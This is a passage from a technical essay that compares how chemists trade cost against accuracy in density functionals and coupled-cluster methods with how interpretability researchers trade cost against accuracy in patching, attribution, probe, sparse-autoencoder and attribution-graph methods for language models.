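Adding an ingredient does not determine what formula to build from it. Perdew prefers to use facts that physicists have proved about the exact functional, even though nobody knows its formula. PBE, which he published with Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof in 1996, is a simple example. Its enhancement factor for exchange is

$$F(s) = 1+\kappa-\frac{\kappa}{1+\mu s^2/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=0.804,\quad \mu\approx0.2195$$

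When the density is uniform, $s=0$ and $F=1$, so the formula gives the known energy of the uniform gas. As $s$ grows, $F$ approaches 1.804 but never passes it, which keeps the exchange energy within the Lieb–Oxford bound, a proven limit on how negative the energy can be. The value of $\mu$ comes from how a nearly uniform gas responds to a small disturbance, and neither constant relies on data from molecules.

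Perdew, Ruzsinszky and colleagues (2005), in *Prescription for the design and selection of density functional approximations*, defend this approach and say that it has succeeded on the first three rungs. SCAN, from 2015, took it furthest and satisfies all 17 exact conditions then known to be within reach of a meta-GGA. The main argument for the approach is that an exact condition holds for every collection of electrons, including molecules and materials that nobody has measured. A formula fitted to ordinary molecules interpolates between them, and Perdew and colleagues warn that it may fail on systems unlike those in the fit.

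The counterargument is that many formulas satisfy all the known conditions, and some give much better energies than others. Donald Truhlar's group at the University of Minnesota therefore fitted flexible formulas with dozens of parameters to large collections of chemical data. These Minnesota functionals can be very accurate. In the comparison by Luise and colleagues, one of them, M06-2X, had an average error about a quarter smaller than that of B3LYP, which is also a hybrid. The danger is overfitting, in which the parameters reproduce the details of the fitted data and the formula does worse elsewhere.

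Head-Gordon treats this as a statistical problem. He writes in Nordholm and colleagues that exact conditions "can only help so much" with approximate functionals. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his student Narbe Mardirossian developed a procedure they called "survival of the most transferable". They built candidate functionals by including or leaving out terms from a general formula of Becke's. They fitted candidates with different numbers of parameters to about 20% of a set of roughly 5,000 chemical energy differences, then chose among them by their errors on the remaining data. An unnecessary parameter lowers the error on the fitted data but tends to raise it on the rest, so this procedure favours simpler formulas.

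Head-Gordon's group searched about 100,000 candidates for a hybrid built on the second-rung ingredients and chose ωB97X-V. They then screened about 4 trillion candidates for a hybrid that also uses the kinetic energy density and chose ωB97M-V, whose errors are spread more narrowly than B3LYP's. According to Head-Gordon, ωB97M-V is clearly more accurate than earlier hybrids with the same ingredients and has about a third as many fitted parameters. It also obeys five exact conditions, so his procedure partly follows Perdew's approach.

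Chemists used the held-back data to help choose the functional from an enormous number of candidates, so these data are no longer a fully independent test. They are also energy differences, like the data used for fitting, so good results on them are evidence that a functional will give good energies for other molecules, but not that it will get other properties right.

### Better energies from worse densities

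A DFT calculation also gives the electron density, which it finds by searching for the density with the lowest energy. The exact functional would give both the exact density and the exact energy. If functionals are getting closer to the exact one, their densities and energies should both improve.

In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov, Perdew and colleagues (2017) tested 128 functionals on 14 atoms and positive ions with two, four or ten electrons, such as the neon atom and boron with three electrons removed. For each, they compared the density, its gradient and its Laplacian (a measure of curvature) with those from an accurate coupled-cluster calculation. They divided each error by the average over all functionals and ranked the functionals by their largest errors. Densities improved until the early 2000s, roughly in the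 order of the ladder, and then worsened while energies kept improving.

The worst results came from functionals developed before 1985 and from recent ones with many fitted parameters. *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a release from Medvedev's institute, reports that the recent group typically had about 20 parameters and that many modern functionals did worse than those of 1974. The best functionals all came from theoretical reasoning. Overfitting is a plausible cause of the recent group's errors. A very flexible formula can acquire wiggles that happen to improve the energies in the fit but distort the density.

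Kepp (2017) soon pointed out, in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, that the study's trend depended on nine functionals from one research group, most of them from 2011 and 2012. Susi Lehtola made the same point on a chemists' mailing list, suggesting that a less catchy version of the result would be that the Minnesota functionals get the density wrong in small systems.

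Kepp also questioned the choice of atoms. Ten of the 14 were ions with charges from +3 to +8, whose electrons are packed far more tightly than those in any ordinary molecule. Ivan Bushmarinov, a co-author, admits in the institute's release that he had asked what anyone could learn from fluorine with five electrons removed. Six had only two electrons, a case in which Hartree–Fock is unusually accurate, so the test favoured hybrids. Hartree–Fock's average density error was 0.92 with these six included and 1.81 without them.

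Kepp also objected that the study measured energy errors and density errors on different molecules. He therefore calculated energies for most of the ions used in the density tests, and found that errors in energy and density rose together for nearly every method. M06-2X, which Medvedev and colleagues had ranked very low, gave good energies for these ions. Medvedev's group answered that the relationship was expected, because both errors grow with nuclear charge, and that they had chosen the ions only to expose internal problems in the functionals. In a follow-up, *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp proposed that progress should mean a fall in both errors.

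Sim, Song and Burke (2018), in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*, made a more general objection. An energy is one number, but a density has a value at every point in space, and there are endless ways to combine its errors into a score. They illustrated this with helium. The density from M11, a Minnesota functional, crosses the exact one at six distances from the nucleus. A score that looked only at those six distances would give M11 a perfect result and put it ahead of every other functional. They propose measuring a density by its effect on the energy, and split the total error into two parts:

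$$\Delta E = \underbrace{\left(\tilde E[\rho]-E[\rho]\right)}_{\text{functional error}} + \underbrace{\left(\tilde E[\tilde\rho]-\tilde E[\rho]\right)}_{\text{density-driven error}}$$

Here $E$ and $\rho$ are the exact functional and density, and $\tilde E$ and $\tilde\rho$ are the approximate ones. For most calculations, including those on Medvedev's atoms and ions, the first part is much larger. The second part matters for some important problems, including reaction barriers and the energy released when an atom gains an electron. When PBE is used to calculate the energy of a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, the approximate density accounts for 5.4 of the 6.5 kcal/mol of error.

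Sim and colleagues conclude that, measured this way, fitted functionals show no sign of having worse densities. Their figures for the simplest atoms are less clear. For helium, the density-driven error was 0.7 kcal/mol with PBE, 2.1 with PBE0 and 3.9 with MN15, a more recent Minnesota functional. For hydrogen with an extra electron, all the functionals did about equally badly. These systems are too few to show whether fitted functionals have worse densities in general.

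In the most useful reply, Mezei and colleagues repeated the test with ten ordinary molecules, including water and nitrogen. They used better reference densities, measured error per electron and averaged the errors instead of taking the largest. Kepp's worry about the ions was justified. Hybrids based on PBE gave the best overall densities with about 80% exact exchange for the atoms and ions, but with about 45% for the molecules. Some rankings also changed. TPSS, a meta-GGA, overtook PBE0, and the fitted functional M06-L moved clearly ahead of LDA. Yet the best functionals of each type were all derived from theory, and Mezei and colleagues judged that the original study's main conclusion still held.

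More recent figures fit a narrower version of the claim. Luise and colleagues tested several functionals on dipole moments, which depend on how charge is spread over a molecule and so give a rough check of the density. B97M-V, which Head-Gordon's group chose by its energies, had a lower average energy error than r²SCAN, which relies on exact conditions (5.6 against 7.3 kcal/mol). But r²SCAN did better on dipole moments, with a typical error of 9.0% against 11.5% for B97M-V. A few large failures account for part of that gap, and one pair of functionals is weak evidence for a trend. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if holding back energy data protects only the accuracy of the energies. Chemists still have no standard way to check the rest. *A step toward density benchmarking* (2023) calls the lack of reliable benchmarks for densities a major outstanding problem.

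### A third-rung functional with fourth-rung accuracy

Microsoft's Skala takes fitting much further than the Minnesota functionals did. It has 385,217 parameters, and its developers trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from their own wavefunction calculations. They removed molecules that also appear in the main tests, apart from those with only one or two atoms. The formula looks like that of a second-rung functional, with a neural network in place of the enhancement factor:

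$$E_{xc} = -\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{6}{\pi}\right)^{1/3}\int\left(\rho_\uparrow^{4/3}+\rho_\downarrow^{4/3}\right)f_\theta(\mathbf{r})\,d\mathbf{r}$$

Without $f_\theta$, this would be the first-rung exchange energy. The inputs to $f_\theta$ are the third-rung ingredients: the density, its gradient and $\tau$. In an ordinary meta-GGA, the factor at one point depends only on the ingredients at that point. In Skala, part of the network also passes information between grid points through a coarser set of points around each atom, so the factor at $\mathbf{r}$ can depend on electrons some distance away. Chemists have usually included such effects by using exact exchange, which takes more computing time, but the computing time for Skala still grows as $N^3$.

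On GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of test problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for ωB97M-V, the best of the widely used hybrids. On 32 of the 55 sets, Skala was the most accurate of the eight functionals compared. When Luise and colleagues trained versions without the part that passes information between points, the error roughly doubled. On a class of reactions for which chemists consider exact exchange essential, Skala's errors were about 2.5 times smaller than those of the best conventional meta-GGAs. Some newer functionals that use more computing have reached 2.5 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, but their developers trained them on part of it.

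*Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (Pöschel, Pototschnig et al., 2026) showed that Skala's results do not depend on one program. The team built Skala into CP2K, a widely used simulation package, and ran 100 reactions drawn from GMTKN55. The average error was 1.255 kcal/mol, against 1.243 in the original software. These are plain averages, so they are lower than the weighted ones. Several of Skala's developers took part, so this is more a check on the programming than an independent test of accuracy.

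Skala also bears on the dispute over exact conditions. Its developers built in only a few, including the Lieb–Oxford bound. They then checked one they had left out, which is that correlation must raise the electrons' kinetic energy, because electrons move faster when they avoid one another. The network mostly violated this condition when trained on atomization energies alone, but satisfied it for the atoms they tried when trained on the full data. This suggests that enough varied data can partly substitute for a proof, although a check on several atoms can't show that the condition always holds. The developers also tracked dipole moments during the last stage of training to check for the problem that Medvedev and colleagues had described. Energies and dipole moments improved together, and Skala's typical dipole error, 4.4%, is lower than that of any of the hybrids they tested.

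A ranking by ingredients therefore still gives a good idea of how much computation Skala needs, but a poor idea of its accuracy, which also depends on the training data. When Luise and colleagues left out reactions, barriers and weakly bound molecules, the same network was only about as accurate as a second-rung functional. *Skala 1.0* reports an error of 3.89 kcal/mol on GMTKN55 for the first public version, which was trained on about 150,000 energy differences. The current version, 1.1, is more accurate and was trained on more data, but its network was also refined, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. Chemists who report a result from Skala need to give the version number, because readers can no longer judge a functional's accuracy from the label "meta-GGA".

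Chemists also need to know which molecules the training data covered. Microsoft described the first version of Skala as suitable for molecules made of main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine, and left transition metals and crystals for later. Skala's accuracy is uneven even among main-group molecules. When Pöschel and colleagues compared eight arrangements of six water molecules, Skala's average error was 5.4 kcal/mol, only slightly below PBE's 6.1. On the cages of 60 carbon atoms, its error was 8.2 kcal/mol, more than three times that of B3LYP.

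Such failures are harder to explain than those of the older functionals. When B88 failed to bind the chains of polyethylene, chemists could trace the failure to a missing ingredient and add it. They can't find such an explanation in the parameters of Skala, Microsoft's functional. Dennis Salahub, who has worked on DFT since the days of Xα, writes in Nordholm and colleagues that Skala beats all records for organic chemistry, "but at what price for interpretability?"

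## Ranking interpretability methods by cost

Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of Jacob's ladder, but they could build a short one for the question of which components of a network cause a given behaviour. One method measures the answer exactly, and several faster ones estimate it. Researchers often compare them on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification, they look for the attention heads that produce the right name.

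### Exact patching and an estimate from one gradient

Activation patching answers the question directly. Researchers choose a score $M$, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word, and a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". If a head's activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a+\delta$ on the second, patching it into the first run changes the score by

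$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head takes 1,024 forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt), plus two to supply the activations. Researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of passes grows with the number of examples times the number of components. Fifty pairs would take 51,200 passes. That is practical for heads but not for smaller components. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, treating each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate component.

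Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, derived it by treating the replacement as a small change. A Taylor expansion of the score around $a$ gives

$$M(a+\delta)=M(a)+\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation, and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. If $\delta$ is small, the later terms are much smaller than the first two. Dropping them leaves

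$$\Delta\approx\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

This is fast because one backward pass, working from the output back to the input, computes the gradient for every activation. Two forward passes give all the differences $\delta$, and each component then needs only a few multiplications.

Nanda calculated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. With a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as long as four forward passes, so it is 30,000 times faster. He admits this comparison is slightly unfair to exact patching, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then look more closely only at the heads that matter.

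The estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). Nanda therefore recommended using the method to find hypotheses to test more rigorously.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to edges, the connections between components. They scored every edge and kept those with the largest scores as the circuit, a procedure they call edge attribution patching (EAP). In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact patching results ($R^2=0.27$) and were about twice as large as the exact values. Averaged over three tasks, however, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out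 by hand. ACDC is an automated method that uses exact patching and needs many more passes. A rough estimate may be good enough for choosing a circuit, because the choice depends only on which edges score highest.

### When the gradient is close to zero

Attribution patching can miss an important component completely. Suppose the output is the logistic function of a single activation,

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

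which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The activation is 6 on the first prompt and −6 on the second. Replacing it lowers the output from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a true change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.00247, and multiplying it by the difference of −12 gives an estimate of −0.030. The estimate misses 97% of the effect. This problem is called saturation.

The estimate can also be too large. If the activation moves from 0, where the curve is steepest, to 6, the estimate is 1.5 but the true change is 0.498. Syed and colleagues found a similar curve when they examined one of their worst overestimates. As they moved the edge gradually from its original activation to the replacement, the score changed fastest at the start.

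One remedy is to measure the slope at several points on the way. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input influences a network's output. In the logistic example, a researcher could divide the path from 6 to −6 into five equal parts and take the slope at the middle of each:

| Activation | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
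|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0081 | 0.0763 | 0.2500 | 0.0763 | 0.0081 |

The average slope is 0.0837, and multiplying it by −12 gives −1.005, within 1% of the true change. Using more points would make the estimate as accurate as needed, because adding up the slope along the whole path gives the exact change.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that saturation was a common problem in attention heads. A head compares a query vector with key vectors to score each earlier position, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the query or key hardly affects it, so the gradient is tiny even if replacing the query or key completely would have a large effect. Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries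 and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also handles components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is twenty times too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer removes part of the indirect effect, so the rest no longer cancels the direct effect. A model with 32 layers needs 32 backward passes, or about half that many if the program reuses intermediate results.

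The extra passes aren't always worth it. Near-cancellations depend heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention heads, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, turns both prompts into the vectors that the model takes as input, makes $m$ blends of the two, and runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

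$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the second prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are the two inputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (the score with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. They use five blends, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much computing as EAP, however many edges the model has. GPT-2 small, the model they tested, has 32,491.

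The blends also fix an extreme case of saturation. Some researchers score a patch by KL divergence, which measures how far the patch moves the model's whole output distribution from the original. Before any patch the divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. With a blended input, the output has already moved, so the gradient is usually not zero.

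On six tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP and often more so. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. When the model had to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher at every size. When the model had to choose a verb that matched the subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges because EAP scored an essential connection too low. That connection ran from the input to the model's first MLP, a type of layer that processes each position separately.

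EAP-IG is more accurate than EAP only by some measures. Its scores correlated better with exact patching on every task, but its total error was not consistently smaller. EAP matched exact patching's ranking of all edges more closely, and EAP-IG did better only among roughly the top 50.

The formula suggests a reason. In the logistic example, only one activation moved from its old value to its new one. EAP-IG blends two whole prompts, so every activation in the network moves at once, and its gradients come from states that never occur when a researcher patches a single edge. More blends make the average more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the exact patching effect. This compromise saves computing because the same five runs serve for every edge.

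Later refinements have had mixed results too. *EAP-GP* (2025) follows a different path between the two prompts to avoid flat regions. On a country-and-capital task, with only 0.8% of edges kept, faithfulness was 44% with EAP, 75% with EAP-IG and 83% with EAP-GP. On indirect object identification, with 1.2% of edges kept, the figures were 65%, 70% and 69%. Researchers sometimes give up on gradients. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with brackets, reports that EAP and similar methods did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. It used exact patching instead, and reduced the computation by testing only the attention heads.

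### Corrections that take longer than the exact answer

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) improved the estimate by keeping the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. In the logistic example, this changes the estimate from −0.030 to −0.206, which is still far from −0.995. They also tried dividing the replacement into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

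The table gives some of their results. They averaged the absolute errors for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects. The last column is for integrated gradients with ten points and one head moved at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
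| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The logistic function shows how this can happen. If the activation moves from 2 to −6, the true change is −0.878 and the ordinary estimate is −0.840. With the second-order correction, the estimate is −3.399. The curve is getting steeper as the activation starts to fall from 2, and the correction extrapolates that steepening all the way to −6, but the curve soon levels off. Shorter steps solve this because each one covers less of the curve. But on the factual task, even five steps barely helped.

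A more basic problem with these corrections is that estimating a particular head's effect this way takes longer than measuring it. Each head needs at least one extra backward pass of its own, while exact patching needs only one forward pass per head, which takes about half as long as a backward pass. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days on one graphics processor (GPU) for each task, and call this infeasible. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours, but they also needed exact patching results for these same models to calculate the errors in the table.

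Chemists don't have this problem with their ladder, since even a double hybrid takes much less compute than CCSD(T) on a large molecule. In interpretability, an approximation is useful for ranking components only if it scores many of them in the same few passes. AtP\* and EAP-IG do this, but a method that corrects each head separately does not.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, got a better estimate than attribution patching with no more passes. They kept the difference $\delta$ but changed the rules of the backward pass, for instance by treating attention weights as constants and by splitting credit equally between two quantities that are multiplied together. Ordinary gradients can count such products twice. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with a network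 that multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results together. Setting the input to zero changes the output from $12\times15=180$ to zero, but the gradient is 120, so attribution patching estimates a change of $3\times120=360$.

On indirect object identification, RelP's estimated effects for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Skala similarly reduced error on the third rung of the chemists' ladder by using a better formula, without much extra computing. The evidence for RelP is narrower, however, because it comes from 100 prompts built from three sentence templates. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated effects are the right size.

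Chemists usually report a method's mean absolute error, and interpretability researchers have begun to do the same. Zhang, Zheng and Wang report both this error and computing time in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, they combined attribution patching with 256 exact measurements in each layer of 14,336 neurons. The total error was about 1% of the total effect, and each layer took between 1.3 and 2.1 seconds. Figures like these let other researchers decide whether the method is accurate and fast enough for their work.

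### When components can replace each other

Even exact patching can make an important component look useless. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions that carry the same information, and no weight on a third. If a researcher removes either of the two positions, softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. Only removing both reveals that the head depends on this information. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which either of two soldiers would have killed the prisoner alone, so stopping just one of them makes no difference.

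The gradient is also close to zero here, and averaging more gradients along the same path would not help, because the exact effect of each replacement is zero. Edin and colleagues therefore designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which estimates the effect of changing several components together. During the backward pass, GIM spreads the attention weights more evenly, so that the gradient depends on positions with different information. It also adjusts for multiplication and for the way the network rescales its activations. GIM did very well on a shared benchmark for finding circuits.

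Zhang and Wang also tested GIM and found that it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the effects of replacing one component at a time, which GIM isn't designed to predict. Hanna and colleagues also found that the circuit from one version of EAP-IG was more faithful than those built from exact patching scores on a task that asks for the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". A circuit's performance depends on how its parts work together, so scoring each part more accurately may not lead to a better circuit.

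### What probes, autoencoders and attribution graphs cost

The other main tools answer different questions, and the work they require is harder to compare because it falls at different stages. Llama-3.1-8B's activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers, so reading one with a trained linear probe takes about 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs about 8 billion to process each token. Most of the work of building a probe is collecting labelled examples, which may be easy when the label is the language of a text and very hard when it is whether a model is lying.

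Training an SAE takes far more compute but requires no labels. In 2024, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the team stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. Researchers can reuse the SAEs for any number of questions, so the compute per study may be low.

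Running SAEs also takes compute. An SAE with 65,536 features needs about 268 million multiplications to encode one activation from Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 3% of what the model uses to process a token. Running one such SAE on each of the 32 layers would take slightly more compute than running the model itself.

Researchers use transcoders to study how a model gets from one layer to the next, which probes and SAEs don't explain. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. This makes it easier to follow a feature's influence through the network, but makes the transcoder much larger. In a model with 32 layers, a set of ordinary transcoders has 32 blocks of output weights, while a cross-layer transcoder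 has $32\times33/2=528$.

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output on a given prompt. They replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder and fixed the attention weights at their values on that prompt. Each direct influence between two features is then a product that a backward pass can calculate. Every feature in the graph requires its own backward pass, so a detailed graph takes much longer to build than a list of attribution patching scores.

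The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the graph also contains error terms. If $y$ is the true output of a layer and $\hat y$ is the transcoder's version, then

$$y=\hat y+e$$

and $e$ appears in the graph as a separate node. With these nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This can make the explanation look more complete than it is, because an error node has no meaning attached and the graph does not trace what caused it. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a model with the transcoder and left out the errors, its top prediction matched the original model's only about half of the time. Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap, since the graph cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another, although researchers have since developed ways to trace this as well. The Anthropic team said that their graphs gave satisfying insight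 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Features also need names before anyone can read such a graph. Researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a short description. They then test the description by having a model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Caden Juang and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier procedure, which had the model predict how strongly a feature activates on every token, would have cost about $200,000. The price per feature fell from about 13 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, mostly because Juang and colleagues gave the model an easier prediction task.

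### Where a ranking makes sense

A ladder is reasonable for methods that estimate the effect of replacing one component at a time, because they all estimate the same number, $\Delta$. A researcher can find $\Delta$ for any component with one more forward pass. Its value depends on the replacement and score the researcher chooses, but for a given choice, two methods that disagree about a component can't both be right. Chemists can't check a functional nearly as easily, because the reference calculation may take thousands of times longer than the DFT calculation.

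On such a ladder, as on the chemists' one, a method that uses more computing would sometimes be less accurate on a particular case. Integrated gradients converges to the exact effect with enough small steps if only one component changes, while chemists have no similar guarantee when they move from one functional to the next. But this guarantee doesn't cover EAP-IG, and the results for Pythia-410M show that moving up one rung can reduce accuracy.

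The ranking has no clear meaning when the methods answer different questions. A probe with more data or a larger classifier still can't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, which requires a method such as patching. A method that takes more computing also isn't always better for a practical task. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that simple linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests in prompts unlike those in the training data, even though the SAEs had taken much more computing to train.

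A more useful guide would therefore group methods by question, and rank them by cost only within a group. The following table is one possible version:

| Question | Method | Main cost | What it approximates | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which components change the output when replaced one at a time? | Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all components | Effect of each replacement | Flat regions and near-cancellation |
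| | RelP | The same | The same | Tested on few tasks |
| | AtP\* | Up to 2 more forward passes and about 1 backward pass per layer | The same | Can still miss components |
| | Exact patching | 1 forward pass per component | Nothing; it measures the effect | Misses components that can replace each other |
| Which connections form a faithful circuit? | EAP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all edges | Effect of each edge | Can leave out essential edges |
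| | EAP-IG | About 5 times as much as EAP | Importance of each edge, averaged between two prompts | More blends don't lead to the exact effect |
| Is a piece of information present? | Linear probe | Labelled examples | The labels | The model may not use the information |
| Which features make up an activation? | SAE | Training; 15% of a model's training compute for one large collection | The activation | Reconstruction error |
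| How did features lead to this output? | Transcoders and attribution graphs | Training, then 1 backward pass per feature | MLP layers, on one prompt | Unexplained error terms and fixed attention |
| What does a feature respond to? | Automatic labelling | From under 0.1 to about 13 cents per feature in 2024 | The texts that activate the feature | A label may fit only the strongest examples |

A researcher with a new model could start with the question they need to answer and, from the group of methods that address it, try the one that needs the least compute. For the first group, they could then measure a few components exactly and report the size of the method's errors. For an SAE or an attribution graph, they can report how much of the activation or the output is missing, but this reconstruction error is weak evidence about whether the features or the explanation are right.

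## Expensive reference calculations in chemistry

When chemists say that a functional is off by 3 kcal/mol, they mean that its answer differs by that much from a reference value. At first, most reference values came from experiments. A measured energy includes effects that a basic calculation leaves out, such as the vibration of the nuclei, which continues even at absolute zero. Chemists had to remove these effects before they could compare the two. For example, it takes 103.3 kcal/mol to split a hydrogen molecule into atoms. The vibration already supplies another 6.2 kcal/mol, so a calculation with the nuclei held still should give 109.5. Liang and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*, note that chemists used data corrected this way to set the parameters of B3LYP.

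Experiments can't supply every value chemists need. Chemists can't isolate a molecule at the top of an energy barrier to measure its energy. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* that the attraction between two molecules is also hard to measure, because temperature and solvent affect the result. From the early 1990s, chemists therefore took more and more reference values from CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster that Krishnan Raghavachari, Gary Trucks, John Pople and Martin Head-Gordon had introduced in 1989. Chemists use CCSD(T) to judge DFT, which Pople, though a sceptic, also helped bring into chemistry.

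### What each coupled-cluster term adds

Coupled cluster starts from the Hartree–Fock arrangement of the electrons, $\Phi_0$, and writes the wavefunction as

$$\Psi = e^{T_1+T_2+T_3+\dots}\,\Phi_0$$

$T_1$ moves one electron to an empty orbital, $T_2$ moves two together, and so on. CCSD keeps only $T_1$ and $T_2$ (S and D stand for single and double). Expanding $e^{T_2}$ gives $1+T_2+\tfrac12T_2^2+\dots$, and the squared term lets CCSD include four-electron moves that consist of two separate pair moves. As a result, the calculated energy of two molecules far apart equals the sum of their separate energies. A method that kept only $1+T_2$ would lack this property, and its error would get worse as molecules grew.

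| Method | What it adds | Computing time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | Each electron in the average field of the others | $N^4$ |
| CCSD | Moves of one and two electrons | $N^6$ |
| CCSD(T) | An estimate of three-electron moves | $N^7$ |
| CCSDT | A full calculation of three-electron moves | $N^8$ |
| CCSDT(Q) | An estimate of four-electron moves | $N^9$ |
| CCSDTQ | A full calculation of four-electron moves | $N^{10}$ |

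Brackets mark a term from perturbation theory, which takes less computing because it calculates the term once instead of solving for it repeatedly. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time for CCSDTQ by 1,024. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) puts the practical limit for CCSDTQ at about 50 electrons in 115 orbitals, on a machine that can hold 10 terabytes of intermediate results. Benzene needs 114 orbitals in the smallest basis set that chemists commonly use for such work.

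CCSD(T), chemists' main reference method, is accurate partly by luck. Karton, Rabinovich and colleagues confirmed in *W4 theory for computational thermochemistry* (2006) that a full treatment of three-electron moves generally lowers atomization energies compared with the (T) estimate, while four-electron moves raise them. CCSD(T) leaves out both corrections, and they partly cancel. CCSDT includes only the first, so it is often less accurate than CCSD(T) even though it takes more computing. Becke's functional also depended on error cancellation, but with CCSD(T) chemists know which terms cancel and can calculate both for a small molecule.

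### Extrapolating to an infinite basis set

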